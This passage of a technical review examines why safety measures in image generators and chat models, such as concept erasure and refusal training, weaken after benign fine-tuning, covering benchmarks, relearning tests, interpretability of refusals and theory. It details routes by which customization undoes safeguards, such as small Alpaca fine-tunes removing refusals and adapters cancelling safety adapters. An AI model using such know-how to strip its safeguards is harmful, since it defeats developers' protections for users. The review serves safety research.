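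The object test is better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on close resemblance. The new pictures in that test showed things like trout, bees, roses and oak trees, yet cars, ships and birds returned almost completely under three of the methods that had at least partly suppressed them.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, more systematically varied how closely the fine-tuning data was related to the erased concept. For each erased concept, they had GPT-4o list ten others, from closely related to nearly random. The list for "golf ball" began with golf club, golf tee, driving range and miniature golf, and ended with frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. They fine-tuned the erased model on 50 pictures of each concept in turn, starting with the closest. A different model, Stable Diffusion 3, generated the pictures, and a classifier removed any that contained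 the erased concept, so stray examples in the training data are unlikely to explain any return of that concept.

The "revival point" was the number of concepts the model had trained on when it met two conditions. A classifier had to find the erased concept in at least 30 percent of the test pictures, and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, had to come within 0.02 of the original model's score.

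With the ESD-u variant, golf balls appeared in none of the pictures before fine-tuning, in 34 percent after fine-tuning on four concepts, and in 54 percent after all ten. The first four concepts all concern golf, though, so most of the return may have come from closely related pictures. The later concepts are more distant, but each stage started from a model already fine-tuned on the earlier ones, so the results don't show whether unrelated pictures alone would bring golf balls back. George and colleagues conclude that concepts revive even when the new data are general or unrelated, but this sequence supports that conclusion less strongly than it may appear to.

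The double threshold also excludes some large changes. Receler, a method that inserts small trained adapters, had removed nudity from every test picture, but after fine-tuning the classifier found it in 61 percent. *The Illusion of Unlearning* doesn't count this as a revival because the CLIP score reached only 0.28, below the required 0.30. It also doesn't count MACE's result for nudity, which rose from 16 to 70 percent. Anyone worried about explicit pictures would probably care more about the classifier's figure.

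### Strictly harmless data

The SPQR benchmark comes closest to ordinary customization. Alam and colleagues took eleven safety methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned each resulting model on data unrelated to the erased content. One dataset had about 5,000 everyday photographs with captions. Another paired photographs with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi. A third contained artistic images, such as cartoons and anime, and a fourth contained medical scans.

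SPQR stands for the four things it measures:

- Safety is the share of pictures that two automatic detectors accept as harmless when the prompts are harmful.
- Prompt adherence is the CLIP score on harmless prompts, divided by that of Stable Diffusion 3.
- Quality measures how closely the statistics of the generated pictures match those of real photographs, on a scale set by the best and worst of the methods tested.
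- Robustness depends on how much the percentage of harmful pictures changes after fine-tuning. If that change is $\Delta$, then

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{R}}$$

A single low score lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Forget-Me-Not, one of the methods, scored 0.884 for safety, 0.940 for adherence and 0.770 for quality, but only 0.149 for robustness. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.686, and the harmonic mean is 0.392.

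The table gives robustness after full fine-tuning on three kinds of data, and the overall score for the everyday photographs.

| Method | Everyday photos | Translated captions | Artistic images | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.606 | 0.866 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.865 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.852 | 0.842 |
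| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.801 | 0.809 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.691 | 0.689 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.464 | 0.740 | 0.575 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.294 | 0.411 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.332 | 0.392 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.502 | 0.843 | 0.166 |

EraseDiff ranks last because it badly damages image quality, not because its safety erodes. AdvUnlearn does poorly even though it was trained to withstand adversarial prompts, which suggests that resistance to such prompts is distinct from resistance to fine-tuning.

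A robustness score of 0.5, not 1, means that fine-tuning changed nothing ($\Delta = 0$), and a score above 0.5 means that the model produced fewer harmful pictures after fine-tuning. By this measure, only four of the eleven methods became less safe after training on everyday photographs and only three after training on artistic images, but six did with translated captions. These results are much more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes a "general safety collapse" and calls methods with scores around 0.68 moderately degraded.

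The size of the changes is harder to determine. If Alam and colleagues applied the formula as printed, with harmfulness in percent, then Forget-Me-Not's score of 0.149 corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, and the lowest robustness score in the benchmark, 0.011, to a rise of 4.5 points. Such small rises fit poorly with a follow-up experiment, in which rerunning the original safety procedure after fine-tuning restored only 60 percent of Forget-Me-Not's earlier safety level. They may have scaled the change differently in practice. Either way, each method would keep its rank and stay on the same side of 0.5, so these results are more reliable than the size of the scores. Alam and colleagues also advise readers to give more weight to the relative ranking than to the absolute score.

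After fine-tuning, picture quality improved for all eleven methods, and prompt adherence improved or stayed the same. Where safety got worse, a user who checked only whether the pictures looked better would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Newer models, and adapters against full training

The weaknesses extend beyond old versions of Stable Diffusion. Alam and colleagues repeated the comparison between ESD and UCE on four newer models. Two of these, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use a transformer instead of the older network design.

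| Model | ESD, everyday photos | UCE, everyday photos | ESD, translated captions | UCE, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.688 | 0.937 | 0.308 | 0.584 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.603 | 0.861 | 0.321 | 0.601 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.559 | 0.850 | 0.300 | 0.620 |
| FLUX | 0.682 | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.630 |

ESD lost safety on every model after training with translated captions, and UCE did not. The two datasets differed mainly in caption language, so the part of the model that processes text seems to matter a good deal here.

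Most people customize models with LoRA adapters rather than retraining the whole model. On the everyday photographs, six of the eleven methods had higher robustness scores with LoRA than with full retraining. STEREO's score rose from 0.383 to 0.923 and ESD's from 0.684 to 0.950. RECE's score didn't change, and UCE's fell from 0.942 to 0.819, below ESD's.

Alam and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update is too small and confined to disturb much of the safety training. Their experiments with different ranks support this. Raising the rank from 4 to 16, which lets the adapter change the model in more directions, lowered ESD's score from 0.981 to 0.867 and UCE's from 0.923 to 0.671. But the LoRA runs lasted one to three passes through the data and the full fine-tuning runs ten to twenty, so some of LoRA's apparent advantage may come from less training.

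LoRA offers no general protection. In the celebrity test, Suriyakumar and colleagues used LoRA for every method except UCE, and ESD's erasure still failed almost completely.

### An erasure made without gradient descent

UCE helps test whether safeguards erode because safety tuning and customization share an optimizer. It calculates its edit from a formula, so gradient descent is first used when the user fine-tunes the model. If erosion required gradient descent at both stages, UCE's erasures should last through fine-tuning.

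Many erased concepts return after fine-tuning. UCE had by far the smallest return in the celebrity test by Suriyakumar and colleagues, even though it was tested under harsher conditions than the other methods. The researchers saw no return after LoRA training, so they retrained the entire network, and the score still rose only to 0.4 percent. In experiments by George and colleagues, golf balls erased with UCE went from 1 to 11 percent of pictures, and dogs went from zero to 5 percent. Dogs erased with ESD went from 18 to 100 percent. RECE, the top method in SPQR, builds on UCE.

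UCE did worse in other tests. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the share of pictures that a classifier recognized as Brad Pitt rose from 4 to 24 percent. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) customized UCE models on four pictures of a dog. Adversarial prompts then produced an erased gun 48 percent of the time, up from 36, and ordinary prompts produced nudity 54 percent of the time, up from 28. In SPQR, UCE also became less safe after training on everyday photographs, with a robustness of 0.384 on a set of adversarial prompts, although it looked very stable on ordinary harmful prompts.

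It also matters whether UCE erased the concept in the first place. George and colleagues found that it had nearly eliminated golf balls but left Van Gogh's style in 31 percent of pictures. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran a similar ten-stage test and found the reverse, with Van Gogh's style in 11 percent of pictures and golf balls still in 80 percent. They attributed the failure to UCE's sensitivity to its settings. A figure for how well UCE's erasure lasts is therefore not very informative without the figure from before fine-tuning.

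Erased concepts can return after UCE, which does not use gradient descent, so an erasure can weaken even when gradient descent did not produce it. UCE's erasures are relatively durable, but the evidence on whether this comes from avoiding gradient descent is poor, because UCE differs from other erasure methods in several other ways.

One difference is that UCE changes only the cross-attention layers. When Aladawi and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, which trains the other layers, it returned at the sixth stage of their tests. It never returned when they used ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention. Van Gogh's style and golf balls also stayed erased with Receler. ESD-x and Receler both use gradient descent, so a trained erasure can last. Aladawi and colleagues think the location of the edit explains much of these results, since ordinary fine-tuning readily changes the layers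 that ESD-u edits.

The location of the edits can't fully explain whether a concept returns, though. Golf balls came back at the fourth stage after ESD-x. The version of ESD that failed to keep celebrities erased in *Unstable Unlearning* also seems to have edited only the cross-attention layers, as UCE does, yet the two methods had very different results.

The methods also differ in what they put in the concept's place. UCE redirects a celebrity's name to a broader term, while ESD only pushes the model away from the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that redirecting the name directly and confining the changes to cross-attention both help. MACE combines a formula with trained adapters, and its celebrity score fell between those of UCE and ESD. This result would be expected if the formula helped, but also if MACE's less direct redirection were the problem.

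A more basic reason to doubt that the optimizer itself makes the difference is that later fine-tuning starts from the model's weights, regardless of how they were produced. UCE's objective is a least-squares problem, so running gradient descent on it for long enough would give practically the same weights as the formula. The two models would then respond to a user's fine-tuning in the same way. The choice of optimizer can therefore matter only if it leads to different weights, for instance because a developer stops training early.

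A fair test would keep the objective, the layers and the list of erased concepts the same and vary only how the developer reaches the solution. These studies all compare complete methods instead. In the celebrity test, the later fine-tuning also differed, with LoRA for most methods and full training for UCE.

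## Whether safety tuning removes an ability or suppresses it

The return of the hundred erased celebrities was a clear case of suppression. Few safeguards have had such a clear test, and from the outside a model that has lost an ability looks much like one that merely doesn't show it. Researchers have three main ways to tell the difference:

- Unrelated training: they train the model further on data that don't contain the ability, and check whether it comes back.
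- Relearning speed: they teach the ability again, and compare the amount of data this takes with what a model that never had the ability needs.
- Internal traces: they look for signs of the ability in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another.

The strongest evidence that safety tuning suppressed an ability, rather than removing it, is that the ability returns after unrelated training. If it doesn't return, it may be gone, or the later training may have been too short or too distantly related to bring it back.

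Whether training data is unrelated to the knowledge a model has unlearned is also hard to judge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examined language models that had unlearned certain knowledge, and found that new text with a similar sentence structure revived the knowledge more than new text on the same topic did. A set of questions about where various people were born might therefore revive a model's knowledge of the birthplace of someone the questions never mention. Most users would judge their data by its topic, so they would find this hard to foresee.

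### A control that never had the ability

Removal means that relearning an ability is as hard as learning it from scratch. "From scratch" could mean starting with random weights or with a model that has had all the same general training but never learned that ability. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show how much this choice matters. They trained small language models on records of chess games but excluded from the loss every move a player made while in check. The models read these moves as input but were never trained to predict them.

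Once the researchers counted those moves in the loss again, even the models that had never been trained on them quickly learned to answer checks. Starting from their most advanced checkpoints, these models needed less than 1 percent of the data that a network with random weights needed, not counting a short warm-up. Training on the rest of the games had already given them most of what the skill requires. A model that learns an ability a hundred times faster than a network with random weights may therefore never have had it before.

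A fair test of whether a skill is gone compares the model with one that never learned it, and by that test, removed skills tend to persist. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to answer checks and made them lose the skill, either by dropping it from training or through deliberate unlearning. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data as these models to reach the same level, even when both started from the same score.

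The researchers also ran the unrelated-training test with this control. Some of the models had unlearned the skill through gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with each step reversed. When training resumed without in-check moves in the loss, these models' scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps. A score of 1 means that the model never prefers a move that leaves the king in check. The never-trained models' scores changed by less than 0.03. This is the same effect as concept resurgence, but here the researchers could rule out fresh learning.

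For image generators, *UNO* (2025) made a similar comparison with models retrained from scratch without the unwanted pictures. The result depended on the dataset.

| Ability | Study | Compared with a never-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a check in chess | Marosi and Antal | Never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as much data |
| Closing a ring in a written molecular formula | Marosi and Antal | Never-trained models needed 4 to 11 times as much data |
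| Making verbs agree with their subjects | Marosi and Antal | Never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much data |
| Drawing an attribute of celebrity faces | *UNO* | The attribute returned more in every unlearned model |
| Drawing a handwritten digit | *UNO* | The digit returned less in every unlearned model |

The figures for verbs are the hardest to interpret, because neither removal method had reduced that skill to the level of a model never trained on it. The digits are an exception and show that a removed skill doesn't always linger, since models that had unlearned a digit were harder to retrain than models that had never drawn it.

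A model never trained on the unwanted data can also show what forgetting should look like. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities, to measure how far the outputs of unlearned language models were from those of a model retrained without that data. On the TOFU benchmark, methods that push down the probability of the unwanted text ended up 0.7 to 1.2 away from the retrained model, while methods that try to restore the earlier probabilities ended up about 0.1 away. The first group had lowered the probability too far, which suggests that they trained the model to avoid the text rather than removing what it had learned.

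ESD, the erasure method that steers a picture away from a concept, has the same tendency by design. A model that had never been trained on Van Gogh would presumably treat his name as an unfamiliar word rather than steer the picture away from his style.

### What happens to refusals inside the model

A chat model that refuses harmful requests has both the ability to answer them and the ability to refuse. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful compliance rate of one of Guo and colleagues' models from zero to 85.7 percent. Those examples can't have taught the model about malware and fraud, so whatever it knew about them was already in its weights while it was still refusing. However, the automatic judge rated whether the answers were unsafe, not whether they were correct, so the figure is better evidence that the model stopped refusing than that its knowledge was accurate.

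Refusals learned through preference training were no more durable. A version trained to refuse with direct preference optimization went from 0 to 67 percent compliance after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and only to 68 percent after 5,000. On a second test set, StrongReject, extra refusal training had raised the model's refusal rate from 45 to 90 percent, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47 percent.

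It is harder to say what happens to the ability to refuse. By 2024 there were several signs that refusals are shallow. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) treated the opening words of an answer as a separate stage of refusing, because attacks that change those words work especially well. The paper also cites Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) for evidence that the weights crucial to safety occupy a very small region of the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to a single direction in the activations, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

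Guo and colleagues build on this with what they call a routing account. They propose that a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, and that safety training mostly adds a route from that representation to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning would then disrupt the route but leave the representation in place. To test this, they trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B with about 10,000 extra refusal examples and compared it before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

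Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each one adds something to a running list of numbers, and after the last layer a final matrix turns the list into a score for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies that final matrix early, after each layer in turn, to see which token would be ahead if the calculation stopped there. Guo and colleagues did this at the position where the answer begins. They chose a set $R$ of tokens that open refusals and a set $C$ of tokens that open compliant answers, and took the gap between the highest scores in each:

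$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(t)$$

Here $z_\ell(t)$ is the score of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and a positive gap means that refusal scores higher than compliance. Before the Alpaca training, the refusal scores rose through the late layers and ended above the compliance scores. After the training, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, and the gap never became positive.

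So the refusal signal was still readable, but a stronger signal overrode it. Leong and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Llama-2 after deliberate attacks, where the last layer mainly boosted the openings of compliant answers. Neither experiment includes a model without safety training, though. Pretraining text contains many examples of people declining to help with crimes, so such a model might also show some rise in the refusal scores. Cao and colleagues' probe has the same limitation. It shows that fine-tuning hadn't erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but not that safety training had created it.

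The logit lens only observes, so Guo and colleagues also intervened. In activation patching, researchers run the same request through two models, copy the running list of numbers from one (the donor) into the other at a chosen layer, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. The effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{recipient}}}{m^{\text{donor}} - m^{\text{recipient}}}$$

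where each $m$ is the final gap between refusal and compliance, with $m^{(\ell)}$ the gap after the patch. An effect of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and 1 means that it carried over the whole difference between the models. The effect grew with depth. At the last layer, numbers from the refusing model restored 96.9 percent of the gap in the fine-tuned one, and a copy in the other direction turned refusal into compliance.

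The 96.9 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a rescaling and the final matrix come after the last layer. A patch at that point practically copies the refusing model's answer into place, and it would do this for almost any behaviour. The patches at earlier layers are more informative. They restored less, which suggests that the late layers of the fine-tuned model push towards compliance even when they start from the refusing model's activations. This fits the routing account.

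Guo and colleagues' third measurement was of curvature, or how fast a loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For each of 100 harmful requests paired with a refusal, they calculated the gradient $g_i$ of the refusal's log-probability, one weight matrix at a time. They then averaged the products of each gradient with itself:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

This is an estimate of the Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, is the curvature in the steepest direction. They did the same with 100 science questions for comparison.

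Before the extra refusal training, curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for the science questions. The steepest direction held 49 percent of the curvature measured across the top 64 directions for refusals, and 27 percent for the science questions. The refusal training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness for refusals kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer. In a model trained on the science questions, sharpness in the same matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

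Guo and colleagues interpret the rise in sharpness as the damage itself, meaning that a route late in the network has become fragile. The rise could equally be a symptom of the model no longer refusing. When a model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is $1 - p$, which is 0.01 at 99 percent and 0.9 at 10 percent. The Fisher estimate squares these numbers, so sharpness for refusals should fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it stops, whatever the cause. This doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the end of the network.

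Refusals were also easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples returned harmful compliance to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Even without further training, starting the model's answer with words such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with 10,000 extra refusal examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the version with 256.

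Guo and colleagues infer that the ability to refuse survived fine-tuning. That's plausible, but they don't compare against a model without safety training, which might also learn to refuse from ten examples. A model could also learn from ordinary text to continue an apology with a refusal. The checks they report after recovery are general benchmarks of knowledge and reading, which wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests too.

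How much of the ability survives seems to depend on the later training. Leong and colleagues attacked Llama-2 in two ways, with openly harmful examples and by changing the model's identity. After the identity change, a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but after the harmful examples it did much worse in the upper layers. When the researchers supplied the first 50 tokens of a refusal, both attacked models still produced unsafe content about half as often as without it. This recovery was much smaller than the near-complete one in Guo and colleagues' best case. Harmless data may do shallower damage, which would explain the difference, but the two teams also used different models and judges.

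### Relearning an erased object or style

Several image studies train a model to produce a concept again after it has been erased. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models to bring each one back, using DreamBooth and a second method adapted from ESD. The figures are the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object.

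| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After the ESD-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

Restoring one of the objects, a cassette player, took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with the other method. Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure suppresses concepts rather than eliminating them. They may well be right, but the speed of recovery can't establish it, because DreamBooth teaches an unmodified model to draw an unfamiliar dog about as quickly.

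Some of their figures look more like new learning than recovery. On a measure of how well pictures match a style, Rembrandt scored 0.186 in the original model, 0.044 after ESD and 0.870 after DreamBooth. A dormant style ought to return to roughly its original score, but this one rose to more than four times that. Golf balls instead became less recognizable, falling from 68.5 percent of pictures after UCE to 15 percent after DreamBooth training on golf balls. Because individual results vary this much, the averages are a rough guide at best.

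*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed Van Gogh's style with six methods, then deliberately restored it over 100 training steps. With the paper's own method, CeFlune, the style appeared in 1 percent of pictures before restoration, 93.5 percent after 50 steps and all of them after 100. With ESD, UCE and two other methods, it appeared in 81.5 to 98.5 percent of pictures by the end. With AdvUnlearn, it rose only from 8 to 27.5 percent.

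AdvUnlearn was among the most fragile methods in the SPQR benchmark, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with its resistance to the restoration runs. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, while those runs retrained only the network that generates the image, so they may have left the safeguard untouched. Resistance to one kind of retraining is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a concept.

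Neither Liu and Zhang nor Li and colleagues compare their models with one that never learned the concept. For a model the size of Stable Diffusion, that comparison would require repeating all of pretraining without Van Gogh's work, and *UNO* omits even the smaller ImageNet dataset because of the cost. A cheaper test would be to teach the original model the style of an artist it doesn't know, using the same number of pictures, and see whether the tuned model relearns Van Gogh's style faster.

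Training on unrelated pictures largely avoids the problem, since pictures without the concept can't teach it to a model. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two methods, ESD and SalUn, to erase Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the model on pictures in other styles. After 1,000 steps of erasure, the style came back in every picture with ESD and in 78 percent with SalUn. After 5,000 steps, it came back in 91 percent with ESD and 9 percent with SalUn.

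The same thing happened in a small model that draws ten classes of object. After 10,000 steps of SalUn, training on the other nine classes brought airplanes back in up to 65 percent of pictures and cats in up to 92 percent. After 20,000 steps, the peaks were 19 percent for airplanes and 81 percent for cats. Whether erasure suppresses a concept therefore depends partly on the concept and on how long the developer runs the erasure. The longer runs may have destroyed more of what the model had learned about airplanes, or they may have made it too hard to recover with that much retraining. With a model this small, it would be practical to train another version from scratch on only nine classes. Teaching both versions to draw airplanes would help show which explanation is right.

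## Why unrelated training reaches the safety update

Suppression explains how an ability can come back, but not why training on something as unrelated as Pokémon pictures would bring it back. The strong reading of the third premise is that a user's update moves the weights along the particular directions that the safeguard depends on. This would almost never happen by chance. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random step has on average only a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length within any given set of $d$ directions. For a model with 8 billion weights and a safeguard that depends on 1,000 directions, that fraction is one in 8 million. If customization regularly weakens safeguards, something other than chance must be moving the weights along those directions.

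### An adapter that cancels the safeguard

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, report the most direct evidence of such steering. They used ESD to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on captioned pictures of Pokémon. At each stage they either retrained the model's own weights or trained a LoRA adapter. The figures are percentages of generated pictures before and after the Pokémon training. The unmodified model scores 73.58% on the first measure and 33.36% on the second.

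| Safety tuning | Pokémon training | Unsafe pictures | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.20 → 13.60 | 1.80 → 2.88 |
| Full | LoRA | 9.20 → 8.92 | 1.80 → 2.28 |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90 → 20.02 | 0.74 → 5.78 |

An adapter trained on top of another adapter did by far the most damage. In the mixed pairing, the share of unsafe pictures fell slightly, though nudity rose. Kim and colleagues suspect that the safety adapter was fragile because it had suppressed nudity more aggressively. Another possible reason is that if the safety adapter adds $BA$ to a matrix, a second adapter of the same rank can learn $-BA$ and cancel it. An adapter can't fully cancel a safety update of much higher rank than its own. This limit might also help explain why LoRA did less damage than full training to six of the eleven safeguards in the SPQR tests.

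Kim and colleagues generated pictures every 200 steps and found that nudity returned before the pictures took on the look of the training data. Unsafe pictures rose steeply at the start, while a measure of similarity to the Pokémon training pictures improved slowly. With only a handful of training pictures, the safeguard weakened early and then stabilized, but with all 848 it kept weakening. In some runs on models treated with SDD, a related erasure method, the unsafe share reached 70 percent.

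To see what each adapter had learned, the researchers subtracted it from the original model instead of adding it, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. Subtracting the safety adapter made the model produce explicit pictures from a mildly suggestive prompt. Subtracting the Pokémon adapter partly suppressed nudity, even with a prompt for nudity. The Pokémon adapter therefore seems to have learned something like the inverse of the safety adapter, although nothing in the Pokémon pictures could have taught it about nudity.

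The researchers' pictures for this come from a single prompt per adapter, and subtracting any adapter might disturb how a model draws people. A second experiment is more convincing because it has a control. The researchers used DreamBooth to train two adapters on the same five photographs of sneakers, one with the safety adapter attached and one without it. They then added each to the original, unprotected model. The model produced harmful pictures 62 percent of the time with the adapter trained alongside the safety adapter, and 32 percent of the time with the other. Because the photographs were the same, the difference must come from whether the safety adapter was attached during training.

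A plausible cause is that the safeguard makes the model slightly worse at ordinary pictures. Erasing nudity raised the model's FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, from 16.5 to about 18. The customization loss measures errors on ordinary pictures, so undoing the safeguard's effect on them may be one of the quickest ways to reduce it. In that case premise 4 is too mild, because weakening the safeguard would directly lower the loss. This would also explain why the model loses the safeguard before it learns the new style, since restoring an ability the weights still hold takes less training than learning a new one.

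The effect extends beyond safeguards that researchers added. Kim and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter for the newer model FLUX.1 on the same Pokémon pictures. When prompts asked for an artist's signature, the released model included one in 3 percent of pictures. After 2,000 training steps, the adapted model included one in 25 percent, even though the training pictures contained no signatures. FLUX.1's developer hasn't published how the model came to leave signatures out, so it's unclear exactly what the training reversed.

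### Training the style without the safeguard attached

If the customization adapter learns to cancel the safeguard because the safeguard is present, the obvious remedy is to take it away during training. Kim and colleagues call this Modular LoRA. The developer supplies the safeguard as an adapter, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$. The user trains a style adapter, $\Delta W^{*}_{\text{style}}$, on the original weights $W_0$ alone, and combines all three afterwards:

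$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W^{*}_{\text{style}}$$

This kept most of the protection in tests on three sets of anime-style pictures. The Danbooru set was deliberately close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, although the researchers checked that none of its pictures showed overt nudity. On prompts that tend to produce exposed body parts, 56.5% of the unmodified model's pictures showed them.

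| Safeguard | Later training | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD adapter | Ordinary LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD adapter | Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD adapter | Ordinary LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD adapter | Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The new subjects and styles came out about as well as with full training, but some safety was still lost. With ESD, nudity still nearly doubled after training on Danbooru. For other harmful content, the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 41.4 percent to an average of 48.7 percent, compared with 66.6 percent under ordinary LoRA. Keeping the adapters apart during training can't prevent every conflict, because each layer still adds their effects together when the model runs.

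The larger practical limitation is that Modular LoRA requires the developer to release the unprotected model with a separate safety file, and relies on every user to put that file back. It suits companies that fine-tune models on their own servers and users who want to keep the safeguard, but it doesn't stop other users from leaving the file out. Kim and colleagues themselves call it an "intermediate solution".

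### Overlap in a linear model

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who documented the return of the hundred celebrities, also tried to prove why such things happen. Their model of a diffusion network is a single matrix $W$ that estimates the noise in a picture. The noisy picture $x_t$ is a mixture of noise, $\epsilon$, and the clean picture, $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0$$

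$\alpha_t$ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The estimate is $Wx_t$. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, and erasure succeeds when $W$'s output has no component along any of them. The gradients from the user's data span another set of directions, $\mathcal{S}$. The overlap $\gamma$ between the two sets is the squared cosine of the angle between $\mathcal{C}$ and the direction in $\mathcal{S}$ furthest from it.

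They prove that the part of the fine-tuning gradient inside the erased directions has at least the size

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

With an overlap of 0.01 and $\alpha_t = 0.9$, that is 0.063. How far the weights then move depends on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If $v$ is the largest variance of the user's pictures along the erased directions, the movement is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t v + (1-\alpha_t)}$$

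For $v = 2$ this gives 0.033, and for $v = 0.1$ it gives 0.33. Where the loss curves only slightly, even a small gradient can move the weights a long way before the loss levels out. The proof assumes that the step reaches the lowest point along the gradient, so a short training run could move the weights less.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap, however small, makes some resurgence inevitable, but the mathematics supports this less well than it seems to. $\gamma$ describes the worst case, so it is zero if even one direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$. Such a direction must exist whenever the user's data span more directions than the erased concept does, and the bound then guarantees only that the gradient is at least zero.

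Calculating the gradient directly gives a cleaner answer. Its component in the erased directions is

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of the output in those directions. The user's data don't appear in this formula at all. Noise fills every direction, so a model that outputs nothing along $\mathcal{C}$ gets part of the noise wrong on every picture, and training on any picture corrects it. This is the same incentive that may have driven the Pokémon adapter, in a much simpler setting.

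But correcting the weights along $\mathcal{C}$ doesn't necessarily bring the concept back. If the user's pictures contain nothing in those directions, the best possible $W$ removes everything there as noise, so the erased content still wouldn't appear. The linear model shows why training would disturb an erasure, but it omits the stored knowledge that lets a real network draw the celebrity again. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to nonlinear networks.

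### Drift caused by curvature

A safeguard could also weaken when the user's first gradient doesn't touch it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can begin at right angles to the directions on which refusals depend and then bend towards them. Their theory applies when three conditions hold:

- Concentration: the safety loss rises steeply along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest.
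- Initial orthogonality: the first gradient of the user's loss has almost no component along those few directions.
- Coupling: as training proceeds, the gradient turns towards them at more than a certain rate.

The coupling condition comes from expanding the path of the weights over a short training time $t$. With $g$ for the user's gradient at the start and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the user's loss,

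$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

The $t$ term gives the initial direction of the weights' path, and the $t^2$ term describes how the path bends. If $g$ avoids the sensitive directions but $Hg$ doesn't, the weights move along those directions by a distance proportional to $t^2$. The safety loss grows as the square of that distance, and therefore as $t^4$.

Two coordinates are enough to see this at work. Let $a$ be the coordinate on which safety depends and $b$ the one that matters for the user's task, with both starting at zero. The safety loss is $\frac{\lambda}{2}a^2$, so $\lambda$ is its curvature. The user's loss is

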